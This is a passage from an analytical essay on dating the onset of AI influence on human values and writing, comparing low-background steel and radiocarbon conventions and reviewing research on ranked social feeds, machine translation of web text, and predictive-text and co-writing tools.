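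The magazine column Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* likens 2022 to 1945, though it also acknowledges that modern steelmaking produces uncontaminated metal.

Text can have an equivalent of low-background steel, at least in its wording. People can still write without AI, and a publisher who watched them do it could build a clean archive in 2030. In practice, most schemes for certifying human writing rely on trust. The Authors Guild began certifying books as human-authored in January 2025 on the basis of a signed agreement. Its rules allowed AI for research and brainstorming as long as a person wrote the text, so a certified book might still contain ideas that came from AI.

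There is no equivalent of fresh ore for values. A volunteer writing by hand in a locked room in 2030 can produce text without AI, but she will have spent years among people who use chatbots and will probably have used them herself. Researchers could look for people with little exposure to AI, but those people would differ from everyone else in age, income and country, and could still be influenced by neighbours who use it. Unlike clean steel and human-written text, records of values from before AI can't be replaced later, so an early cutoff matters more for them than for a training archive.

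Armour from the 1930s shields a detector today as well as it would have then, but snapshots of values and language go out of date. Speer addressed this problem in the wordfreq library by treating the whole period from 2019 to 2039 as the present when estimating how often people mention particular years. That is a sensible workaround for a list of words, but a record of what people think about marriage or immigration can't be corrected in a similar way.

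### Two other dates from the nuclear age

Nuclear tests affected two other attempts to fix a date, one of which succeeded. Archaeologists estimate the age of wood or bone from its carbon-14, which living things take in from the air and that decays after they die. They give the result in years "before present", with the present fixed at 1950. Once corrected for past changes in the atmosphere, an age of 600 years before present means a date of about 1350.

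Radiocarbon laboratories count years from 1950, a round number close to the publication of the first radiocarbon dates in December 1949. Bombs had been producing fallout since 1945, but the heaviest testing, which nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the northern atmosphere by the mid-1960s, came after 1950. People had also been burning coal and oil for so long that carbon from these fuels, which contains no carbon-14, had diluted the carbon-14 in the air. Laboratories therefore base their standard for "modern" carbon on wood that grew in 1890, corrected for radioactive decay, so the material they treat as clean is older than the year from which they count.

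The convention of counting ages back from 1950 works because little depends on the choice of year. Counting from 1960 would only add ten years to every age. Archaeologists could accept 1950 without agreeing that anything important happened that year.

The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch defined by human influence on the planet. Scientists have proposed that it began with the spread of farming thousands of years ago, the European colonization of the Americas, the steam engine in the late eighteenth century, or the first nuclear test in 1945. A working group of geologists eventually chose 1952, when plutonium from hydrogen-bomb tests began to appear clearly in the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario. In March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, and the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result.

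Plutonium is a good geological marker because it is easy to measure and settled across much of the world within a few years. But many critics objected that a 1952 start left out farming, colonization and industry, which had already transformed much of the planet. Some preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, a change that unfolded at different times in different places and needs no single start date.

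A cutoff for AI influence is more like the start of the Anthropocene than like 1950, the year from which radiocarbon dates are counted, because anyone who trusts the earlier record depends on the claim that it contains little AI influence. The release of ChatGPT is a sharp and nearly worldwide marker, much like the plutonium. Critics could object that ranked feeds and machine translation had an influence before ChatGPT, just as farming and steam did before the plutonium. The radiocarbon standard suggests a partial solution. A developer could count from a well-known year such as 2022 but take the values themselves from an older record, as laboratories count from 1950 but rely on wood from 1890.

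## Ranked social media feeds as the starting point, 2009 to 2018

By August 2013, more than a billion people used Facebook each month, and software that had learned from their past behaviour ranked the posts in their feeds. ChatGPT was released nine years later, in 2022. Anyone who dates the start of AI influence on values to 2022 therefore has to explain why ranked feeds don't count as AI influence.

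A typical user had about 1,500 posts waiting each day, and Facebook's software gave priority to roughly 300 of them. Blackman's *How does Facebook decide what to show you?* quotes the company as saying that it didn't simply show the newest posts first because people read fewer posts and liked and commented less when it tested that order.

### When the ranking became learned

Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006. At first, employees adjusted the ranking themselves, showing more photos or fewer updates from apps after users sent angry emails, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*. They later used a formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of post and its age. Facebook's engineers said in 2013 that machine learning had replaced EdgeRank about two and a half years earlier, which puts the change in early 2011. The new model had as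 many as 100,000 weights.

In 2009, Facebook's staff still set the feed's ranking rules by hand. If only systems that learn from data count as AI, the feed qualifies from 2011.

MarTech and the Knight First Amendment Institute together give the main steps:

| Date | Platform | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Facebook | News Feed begins, with ranking adjusted by hand |
| By 2010 | Facebook | EdgeRank orders posts with hand-set weights |
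| Early 2011 | Facebook | Machine learning replaces EdgeRank |
| 2012 | YouTube | The goal changes from clicks to expected watch time |
| February 2016 | Twitter | A ranked timeline replaces a mostly chronological one |
| 2016 | YouTube | Researchers describe a neural recommender that learns from what people watch, not from their ratings |
| 2016 | TikTok | ByteDance launches an app whose main feed hardly depends on whom the user follows |
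| 2018 | Facebook | "Meaningful social interactions" becomes the measure for ranking posts |

These changes differed in kind. In 2012 YouTube replaced clicks with another measure of engagement, because rewarding clicks had filled the site with misleading and sexualized thumbnails. In 2018 Facebook gave a new goal to a system that had been learning for seven years. TikTok went furthest in letting software choose posts from strangers, while Twitter's ranked timeline began with posts from accounts that people already followed.

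People also began using ranked feeds at different times. In a 2023 survey of active users of X, formerly Twitter, 24% still used the chronological feed. Amazon had learned recommendations in the late 1990s and Netflix had them from 2000, before any of these feeds, but they suggested products and films and played little part in which political opinions people saw. The move to ranked feeds took most of a decade, so choosing any one year means deciding which platform or change matters most.

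### How a goal with no values in it can change them

The Knight First Amendment Institute pieced together Facebook's 2018 system from company statements and leaked documents. Each post received a score of roughly

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will respond to the post in a certain way, such as by liking, commenting on or resharing it. The software learned these probabilities from people's behaviour. Each w is the weight that Facebook staff chose for the corresponding response. The system then adjusted the score for how close the user was to the poster. Facebook's stated aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands.

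Facebook's feed ranking counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. In a made-up example, a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's baby photo and a 0.1% chance of resharing it, but a 2% chance of liking an angry post about immigration and a 1% chance of resharing it. Ignoring other responses, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.001 × 30 = 0.23 and the angry post scores 0.02 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.32, so the angry post ranks higher. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5. The photo would then rank higher, with a score of about 0.20 against 0.035 for the angry post.

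The ranking formula has no term for immigration or anger, but the score it produces determines which post the user sees first. In 2019, Facebook's staff found that posts which spread widely were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, a result they had not intended.

An engagement score also doesn't measure whether the user is changing. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a recommender could completely overwrite somebody's preferences and still seem to perform well, as long as the person stayed engaged. In their simulation, even a system that pursued only immediate engagement drew users' preferences together, though less strongly than one that planned for the long run. This is relevant to the 2010s, when most recommenders pursued only immediate engagement.

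People often engage with things they don't want, so a feed ranked by engagement does not necessarily give them more of what they already value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking selected for them.

Feeds can also influence people who never open them. Politicians and journalists adapt to what ranks well, and a voter with no social media account may still hear the same politicians on television. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites research in which American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts attracted more attention. It also quotes a former social media producer at Fox News who said staff deliberately posted divisive material to get comments.

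### Taking the ranked feed away

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while the other volunteers kept the ranked feed. Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the researchers had predicted chronological feeds would reduce polarization.

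The change had a large effect on what people saw and did. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content than the ranked feed. But the researchers found no significant change in people's political knowledge, in how far apart they were on issues, or in affective polarization, meaning how much more people dislike the other party than their own.

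Another experiment in the project ran for the same three months and cut the content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

However, Facebook's ranked feed was unusual at the time. Meta made 63 emergency changes to it around the election, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over this period. The volunteers who kept the ranked feed were therefore probably using a version that showed less news from untrustworthy sources than the one people had used for years. This weakens the null result as evidence about ordinary feeds, but it doesn't show that ordinary feeds change minds,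 because Bagchi and colleagues did not study attitudes.

### Switching it on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching between the chronological and ranked feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, chosen at random. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

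People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The two groups differed by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events.

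Switching the ranked feed off moved the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant even though this group was three times as large. Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists, and people who had switched to it were more likely to follow such accounts. If they had then gone back to chronological order, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Long-standing users of the ranked feed already followed accounts they had found through it, so they kept seeing posts from those accounts after Gauthier and colleagues turned the ranking off.

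People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more likely to have been to college than other users. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much control they wanted over what they saw.

This result comes from 2023, after Elon Musk bought the platform. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016. That makes an earlier influence on opinion more plausible, but the study examined the content of feeds, not users' beliefs.

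The opinions that moved also concerned policy and current events. Opinions of this kind may be much easier to change than values. In the University of St.Gallen's summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the researchers suggest that deeper political identities might take far longer than a several-week experiment to shift.

### Changing the order of posts

Two other experiments used browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds without the platforms' cooperation. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Americans who used X in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved such posts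 down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

People who saw less of this material rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But they took the final measurements soon after the week ended, so the effect may not have lasted. Most participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

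*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reported a longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran for six months, from before the 2024 US presidential election until after the inauguration. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as raising posts that might appeal to both parties or adding news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, whereas in recent decades it had widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year. The alternatives had no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

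The effect after several months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The comparison is rough, because the two teams changed feeds in different ways and Stray and colleagues could not alter what people saw on their phones. Still, it is a reason not to estimate the effect of a decade by multiplying the effect of one week.

Both experiments show that the order of posts can change how people feel about one another. Dating the onset, however, depends on how much the platforms' own ranking had already influenced people by 2024, which neither experiment measures.

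### How both results can be right

Taking a ranked feed away from someone who has used it for years does not test the same thing as giving it to someone new. By September 2020, Facebook had been ranking posts with machine learning for more than nine years. During that time, its users had chosen friends, pages and groups and formed habits and opinions. Three months of a chronological feed would not necessarily undo much of this.

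Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranked feed has raised its users' support for a policy from 47.5% to 52.5%, and that half of this increase would fade in two years without the feed. After three months without it, support would have fallen by only about 0.4 points. By the formula used earlier for surveys, researchers would need about 228,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. They would need only about 1,570 in each group if they could instead give the feed to people who had never used it, and support among them rose by the full 5 points.

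Ranking still indirectly affected the volunteers with chronological feeds in 2020, because their friends used ranked feeds, which affected what those friends saw and passed on. The researchers mentioned this and the study's short duration as possible reasons for their null result.

Experiments in which people leave a platform give some support to the idea that the accounts they follow matter. Gauthier and colleagues point out that Facebook users who deactivated their accounts in 2018 became less polarized. But deactivation removes posts from followed accounts as well as the ranking, so it measures the effect of the whole platform, including any effect it would have had with a chronological feed.

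The null results on Facebook and Instagram could mean that ranking had already had a lasting influence, or that it never had much effect on political attitudes. The 2020 experiments are consistent with both explanations. The evidence that a company's own ranking shifts opinion comes mainly from X, and a shift there in 2023 doesn't establish that ranking had the same effect on other platforms in 2013.

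The possible dates range from early 2011, when Facebook began using learned ranking, to 2023, when researchers first measured an effect of X's own ranking on political opinion. ChatGPT had already been released by then. Surveys from the 2010s might narrow the range.

Even the effect on X might be too small to count as an onset for a whole country. Suppose the ranked feed had already moved the 76% of participants who used it by 5 points, about as much as it moved opinion on the Trump investigations among new users. The shift across all active users would be about 4 points. If active users made up a fifth of the country's adults (an invented figure), national opinion would have moved by 0.8 points, which is below a one-point threshold. Effects from Facebook, YouTube and other platforms could add to that shift or partly cancel it.

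### Choosing posts and writing them

Ranked feeds only select and order posts, and people still wrote the posts of 2015. For an archive of human writing used to study vocabulary or train a language model, none of the dates from 2009 to 2018 matters.

Software can affect a record of values just by selecting posts, without writing any. On X in 2023, news organizations wrote 27% of the posts in participants' chronological feeds but 11% of those in their ranked feeds. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 27% in the ranked ones. People who switched to the ranked feed changed some of their opinions. Piccardi and colleagues also changed people's feelings towards the other party by reordering posts that were already circulating on X.

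How much this matters for an archive depends partly on the collection method. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the top 1% of authors on Twitter receive 80% of all views. A collection that samples every post equally gives little weight to this small group, and ranking affects such a sample mainly by influencing what people thought and chose to write. A collection of the most popular posts also reflects which posts the feed promoted. A survey of randomly chosen adults avoids that bias, but not the influence of feeds on their opinions.

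## Machine translation as the starting point, 2006 to 2016

Translation software writes new sentences, whereas a ranked feed leaves the wording of posts unchanged. Website owners were publishing machine translations in bulk years before any language model could write an essay. This is a reason to end an archive of purely human writing well before ChatGPT, perhaps as early as 2006, when Google launched a translation service that had learned from data.

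### Two decades of growth

Companies had sold machine translation since the 1970s, and free versions were online by late 1997, as Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues note in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024). Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) says the company's first service, in 2001, translated eight languages to and from English, but not very well, and hardly improved for several years. An early version of its replacement took 40 hours and 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences. A year later the system could translate a sentence in under a second, which made the 2006 launch possible.

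Google has published usage figures on several anniversaries of Google Translate's launch. Turovsky's *Ten years of Google Translate* (2016) gives the figures for 2016, and Yao gives those for 2026.

| Date | Languages | Users | Amount translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 2 | Hundreds at first | Not given |
| April 2012 | 64 | Over 200 million a month | About 1 million books' worth a day |
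| April 2016 | 103 | Over 500 million | Over 100 billion words a day |
| April 2026 | Almost 250 | Over 1 billion a month | About 1 trillion words a month |

The 2016 rate comes to about 3 trillion words a month, three times the 2026 figure, so Google probably counted differently in the two years.

These totals are a poor guide to how much machine translation entered public text, because most translations appear only on one person's screen. Many are also short and personal. In April 2026 the most frequently translated phrase was "thank you", and "I love you" was near the top.

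### Clumsy sentences and smooth ones

The statistical system of 2006 built sentences from separately translated pieces. The pieces were often idiomatic but fitted together awkwardly, especially between languages with very different word order. Och warned that the system translated news better than novels and advised against trying poetry. Readers could often tell that a machine had produced the result.

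The neural system of 2016 wrote more smoothly than Google's statistical system, which had begun producing translations ten years earlier. Its mistakes could be hard to spot, since a sentence with a missing word can still read well. Machine translation therefore became harder to find and remove from an archive starting in 2016. Old output also stays online, so a web page from 2019 may contain a translation made with 2010 technology.

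### Counting translated sentences

Thompson and colleagues looked for machine translation by finding sentences that appear on the web in several languages. They started from an existing collection of sentence pairs, drawn from 32 crawls of the web between December 2017 and February 2020. Its makers had used a model that represents each sentence as a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and had paired the closest sentences across languages. Thompson and colleagues merged these pairs into groups, so that if "hello" was paired with "hola" and also with "olá", all three went into one group. After they removed duplicates, 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages remained.

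Of these sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups covering three or more languages. Paying people to translate a web page into eight languages would be expensive, and the quality of the text also suggests that machines translated it. A program that estimates translation quality gave an average of 74.5 to pairs from groups of two languages, but 68.3 to pairs from groups of eight or more. That method will work less well on newer pages, because better translation software leaves fewer flaws to detect.

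The 57.1% is a share of the sentences that have a translation, not of the whole web. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a match in any other language, and those include originals. Not every sentence in a large group is a translation, either. If each group contains one original, the translated sentences in groups of three or more languages make up about 44% of the collection.

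Web crawlers follow links, and pages often link to their own translations, so the crawls may contain too many translated pages. But the matching software misses some translations, particularly in languages with little text online.

Those smaller languages had the most machine translation. In the ten languages with the least text, the average sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced a large fraction of all web text in such languages. However, they could calculate the translated share of all text only for the 54 largest languages, so their conclusion is an extrapolation for the other 36.

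### Yiddish pages that nobody wrote

In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) counted pages directly for one small language, examining all 143,708 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4, a large web collection for training language models. They probably used the copy that the research institute Ai2 added to its *c4* dataset in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

They looked for web addresses with a Yiddish language code and checked whether each site existed in many other languages. In a sample, the suspected machine-translated sites averaged 25 language editions, while genuine Yiddish publishers had at most two. At least 29.8% of the pages appeared to be machine translations. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. Excluding the Hebrew pages, the machine-translated share rises to at least 38%.

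Most of the translated pages were spam, such as gambling, gaming and pornography sites. Katz and colleagues point out that today's native Yiddish speakers live mainly in Hasidic and other strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, which are very unlikely to be the audience for such sites. The pages heavily contaminate the archive as a record of Yiddish writing, but they may have had almost no influence on Yiddish speakers.

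### Wikipedia in small languages

People do read Wikipedia, so machine translation there is a more plausible influence. The Wikimedia Foundation introduced its Content Translation tool in 2014 to help volunteers translate articles. According to Ozurumba (2021), the tool had helped create a million articles by November 2021, and editors deleted those articles less often than ones written from scratch.

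The latest figures come from *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compares how Wikipedia's language editions frame the same topics. Its audit flagged 13.3% of 889 articles because they came from the translation tool or because bots had created or mostly edited them. The share was 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106 articles), 15% in Hindi, and 7% or less in most European languages.

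The Swahili figure covers only articles on the study's chosen topics. It also combines translations that volunteers may have carefully corrected with text that bots may have produced by filling in templates, without translating anything. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that template-filling bots account for much of the Swedish and Cebuano editions. Such bots are older than Google's statistical system. In 2002, a program called rambot began turning US census data into English articles about towns. Rambot had not learned from data, so it would not count as AI under the rule adopted earlier.

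Since then, translation has started to merge with text generation. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes an organisation that pays contributors to translate articles with language models. Editors found that some translations introduced errors. One draft about a French noble family cited a specific page of a book, but that page did not mention the family.

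### What translation could do to values

Translation could affect values by giving people access to opinions from elsewhere. It can also change how those opinions sound.

The first route probably carries ideas out of English more than into it. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of Thompson and colleagues' English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in just two languages, but 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. The researchers then searched for the sources of 100 such opinion sentences. Most came from low-effort articles on subjects like being taken more seriously at work or deciding to be happy. The articles seemed to have been written in English, and site owners had probably translated them in bulk to earn advertising money. Such advice contains assumptions about ambition and the good life, and it could spread them to other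 cultures if people there read it.

Machine translation can also narrow a language's vocabulary. Yiddish is a Germanic language with many words from Hebrew and Aramaic, including much of its religious vocabulary. Words from those two languages made up 10.2% of the content words on the known Yiddish pages but 3.6% on the machine-translated ones. Katz and colleagues take this as a sign that translation software replaces them with Germanic or international words. Some of the gap must come from subject matter, since a gambling site needs few religious terms. A fairer comparison would use human and machine translations of the same text.

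There is little sign that translation has made Wikipedia's language editions frame topics alike. If it had, leaving out the flagged articles should have increased the measured differences between editions, but for religion the average difference fell slightly, from 0.034 to 0.032. The audit covered only part of the study's articles, so it could have missed an effect.

Translation software can also specify details that the original left open. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". A program that translates a Turkish sentence about a doctor into English usually has to choose between them, and if it learned from texts in which most doctors are men, it will tend to write "he". Over millions of sentences, this could make the link between medicine and men stronger in an English archive than in the Turkish originals. That alone would not show whether readers became more likely to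 think of doctors as men.

The effects on text are well supported, but the studies by Thompson, Katz and their colleagues did not measure readers' attitudes. An experiment could do so by giving some people a human translation of a foreign article and others a machine translation, then asking both groups for their views on the subject. This would isolate the effect of wording but miss the effect of access, because many people would never have read the article without the software. Measuring the effect of access would require a third group that receives no translation.

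The effect of access could be much larger than the other. Foreign newspapers can change a reader's mind even if the software translates every sentence correctly. Researchers would find it very hard to use surveys to separate this effect from those of travel, immigration or foreign television.

### One cutoff, many languages

A single worldwide cutoff treats languages unequally. In an archive that ends in 2021, most English text would be free of machine translation, while more than a third of the Yiddish pages might have come from translation software. Checking the archive as a whole would not reveal the problem. Yiddish makes up roughly 0.002% of the full mC4 collection's 6.6 billion or so pages, so the overall share of machine-written text would barely change even if a machine had written every Yiddish page.

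The size of a language is not a reliable guide either. Google's translation software covered 64 languages in 2012, including Yiddish and Swahili, and almost 250 by 2026. A language that no major system supported in 2021 may have a cleaner archive from that year than a larger language that Google added ten years earlier. The earliest date Google's software could have contaminated a language therefore varies by up to two decades. Chatbot-generated pages, which came later, also vary by language.

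An archivist could instead keep the 2021 cutoff and remove the translations. Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering sentences by the number of languages in which they appear. They also report that, in small languages, simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins remove most of the matched text that another project collected from the web.

Katz and colleagues built a new Yiddish collection of 915 million words from sources they trusted. It is a far better sample of human-written Yiddish than the web pages, but it is a poor guide to what Yiddish speakers valued in 2021, because about 79% of the words come from digitized books, mostly from the past hundred years. A survey of Yiddish speakers would be more useful for that purpose, and spam sites they never visited would not have affected their answers.

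## Autocomplete and Smart Compose as the starting point

People mostly encounter machine translation as readers, whereas predictive text suggests words to them as they write, while they are still deciding what to say. If those suggestions change what people write, and people then come to believe what they have written, AI influence on values could have begun years before the first popular chatbot. The natural start date under this argument is 2018, when Google introduced Smart Compose and began suggesting sentence completions in Gmail.

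### From search boxes to email

Engineers first developed predictive text for poor typists and people with motor impairments (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020, *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*). Google Suggest brought a similar idea to search in 2004. A search suggestion can steer someone towards a question, but it rarely ends up in text that other people read. Phone keyboards matter more for an archive, because people type many of their public posts and reviews on phones. These keyboards usually show three suggested words above the keys, and by 2020 both Android phones and iPhones had the feature on by default.

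Google's first such feature for email was Smart Reply, which it introduced in late 2015 in Inbox, a separate app for Gmail users. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked. A small neural network first selected which messages would get suggestions, about 11% of the total. It was meant to skip newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. A language model then picked three replies from a vetted list of common ones. The model strongly favoured agreement, such as "Sure, I'll be there". When the best options included a yes but no refusal, the software put a refusal in third place. About 20% of the suggestions people used came from the third position.

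In 2016, Smart Reply helped write 10% of the replies people sent from Inbox on phones. The share had reached 12% by May 2017, according to *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail* (Bullock, 2017), which announced the feature's arrival in the main Gmail apps. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec et al., 2023) instead gives 12% as the share of all Gmail messages, or about 6.7 billion emails a day. This probably misreads Google's figure, which covered only phone replies in Inbox. Digital Trends described Inbox at the time as a niche product, while Gmail as a whole had more than a billion monthly users.

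The best-known figure for Smart Compose, a billion characters of typing saved each week, is a small saving per user. Chen and colleagues put the number of Gmail users at more than 1.5 billion in 2019, so the average saving was less than one character per user per week. Even if only 1% of users had the feature on and used it, each would have saved about 67 characters a week, or roughly one sentence.

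### How Smart Compose chooses a phrase

Google trained the English version on billions of emails. After almost every keystroke, the model estimates how likely each of 50,000 words is to come next. The software keeps a small set of promising phrases, extends each one by a word, drops the least likely and repeats the process until the phrases reach the end of a sentence or a length limit. This method is called beam search. A finished phrase of L words then receives the score

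score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

where each p is the probability that the model gave to that word in its place. Without the division by L, long phrases would do badly simply because they contain more words. The highest-scoring phrase appears only if it passes a threshold, which engineers set according to how often they want suggestions to appear.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that someone has typed "Look f". The model gives "forward", "to", "seeing" and "you" probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, so the phrase's score, its average log probability, is about −0.19. Someone else has typed "I think the new tax is", and the most likely next word, "unfair", has a probability of only 0.15, for a score of about −1.9. With a threshold of −0.5, only the first person sees a suggestion. The threshold therefore tends to keep Smart Compose from making suggestions on disputed questions,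 because the software can't easily predict what somebody will say about them.

Chen and colleagues compared suggestions with what people went on to type in real emails. About 67% of suggestions from the type of model Google chose for Gmail matched the person's words exactly. The rate was 85% for single words and 32% for five-word phrases. Most suggestions would therefore have saved some typing without changing the email, though longer ones could have changed it more.

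Google later mixed in a second, much smaller model for each user, trained on the emails they had sent in the past few months. In tests, the suggestions were most accurate when this personal model had 40% of the weight. The personal model makes the suggestions more like what the user already writes, which should reduce any influence from other people's phrasing.

Smart Compose could pick up a slant that nobody had intended. In test emails, the model suggested "him" after a mention of meeting an investor and "her" after a mention of a nurse. Engineers responded by removing every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

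### Effects on wording

In 2018, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos published *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, an experiment testing whether slanted suggestions lead to slanted writing. They first trained a predictive system on restaurant reviews, with equal numbers at each rating from one to five stars, but its suggestions still leaned positive. Raters judged phrases suggested at the start of a sentence more positive than the reviewer's own words in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions had no clear lean.

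The researchers then asked 38 people to write four restaurant reviews each on their phones. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reviews averaged 1.22 for positive content with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones. That gap is about three-quarters of the one associated with an extra star in the writer's rating of the restaurant. Negative content did not change significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average.

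Participants also rated each restaurant again after reviewing it, and the slant of the suggestions had no significant effect on these ratings. With only 38 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change of opinion. Still, the evidence that the suggestions changed the wording of the reviews is clearer than the evidence that they changed what people thought of the restaurants.

Everyone in that experiment saw some kind of suggestion, but for the 2020 paper Arnold and colleagues added a comparison without suggestions. They had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs each, and counted the words that the keyboard would not have predicted. Captions contained an average of 6.7 such words without suggestions and 5.6 with them, a drop of about one in six. Captions written with suggestions were also slightly shorter. One possible reason is that someone about to type "green tennis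 court" sees "tennis" suggested and skips "green". Captions still had fewer unpredictable words when the keyboard hid its less confident suggestions, much as Smart Compose does.

Arnold (2020), a dissertation on the same research, reports that suggesting whole phrases made writing more predictable than suggesting single words. But the caption keyboard was trained on other photo captions, so its suggestions fitted the task unusually well. Arnold and colleagues declined to claim that commercial keyboards had effects of the same kind or size.

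Single-word suggestions can also affect the content of a story. For *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) asked 414 people to write short stories, some of them with suggestions that either followed or contradicted stereotypes about gender and sexuality. Suggesting that a character in a male-dominated profession was a woman sometimes led to more stories about women in such jobs. Most stories were still stereotypical, partly because people overrode suggestions that contradicted stereotypes much more often. Predictive text may therefore be better at reinforcing habits than at changing them. Slowing a change in attitudes would also count as influence.

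### Effects on relationships

Hohenstein and colleagues tested Google's smart replies, so their work is a better guide to the years before 2020 than experiments with specially built assistants. In the first of two experiments, 219 pairs of people discussed a policy issue in a messaging app, and the researchers randomly chose who could use smart replies. These replies made up 14.3% of all messages. People saw partners who used more smart replies as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

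By contrast, people who suspected their partner of using smart replies rated the partner as less cooperative. But they were poor at guessing, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use.

The second experiment split 291 pairs into four groups, which had Google's smart replies, only positive smart replies, only negative ones or none. Conversations with negative replies had a more negative tone than those with positive replies or Google's. Conversations with Google's replies were not significantly more positive than those without smart replies. The tone of what people typed themselves hardly differed between the groups.

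In the first experiment, by contrast, people typed slightly more positive messages of their own when their partner used more smart replies. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes a study by Mieczkowski and colleagues that agrees with the second experiment. Smart replies were more positive than people's normal messages, but the people who saw them did not write more positively themselves. There is good evidence that accepted suggestions alter the tone of a conversation, and weaker evidence that this spreads to the rest of what people write.

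### Effects on opinion

The most direct evidence that a writing assistant can change minds comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a Reddit-style post of at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant running on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, which the researchers had set to produce arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad.

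The assistant received a hidden instruction, placed before the participant's text, about which side to explain. In early trials, GPT-3 still followed participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions and would more often continue in the writer's direction.

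A separate group of 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The effect was largest among those who finished quickly, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

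In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (0.19 standard deviations, against 0.22 for the favourable one).

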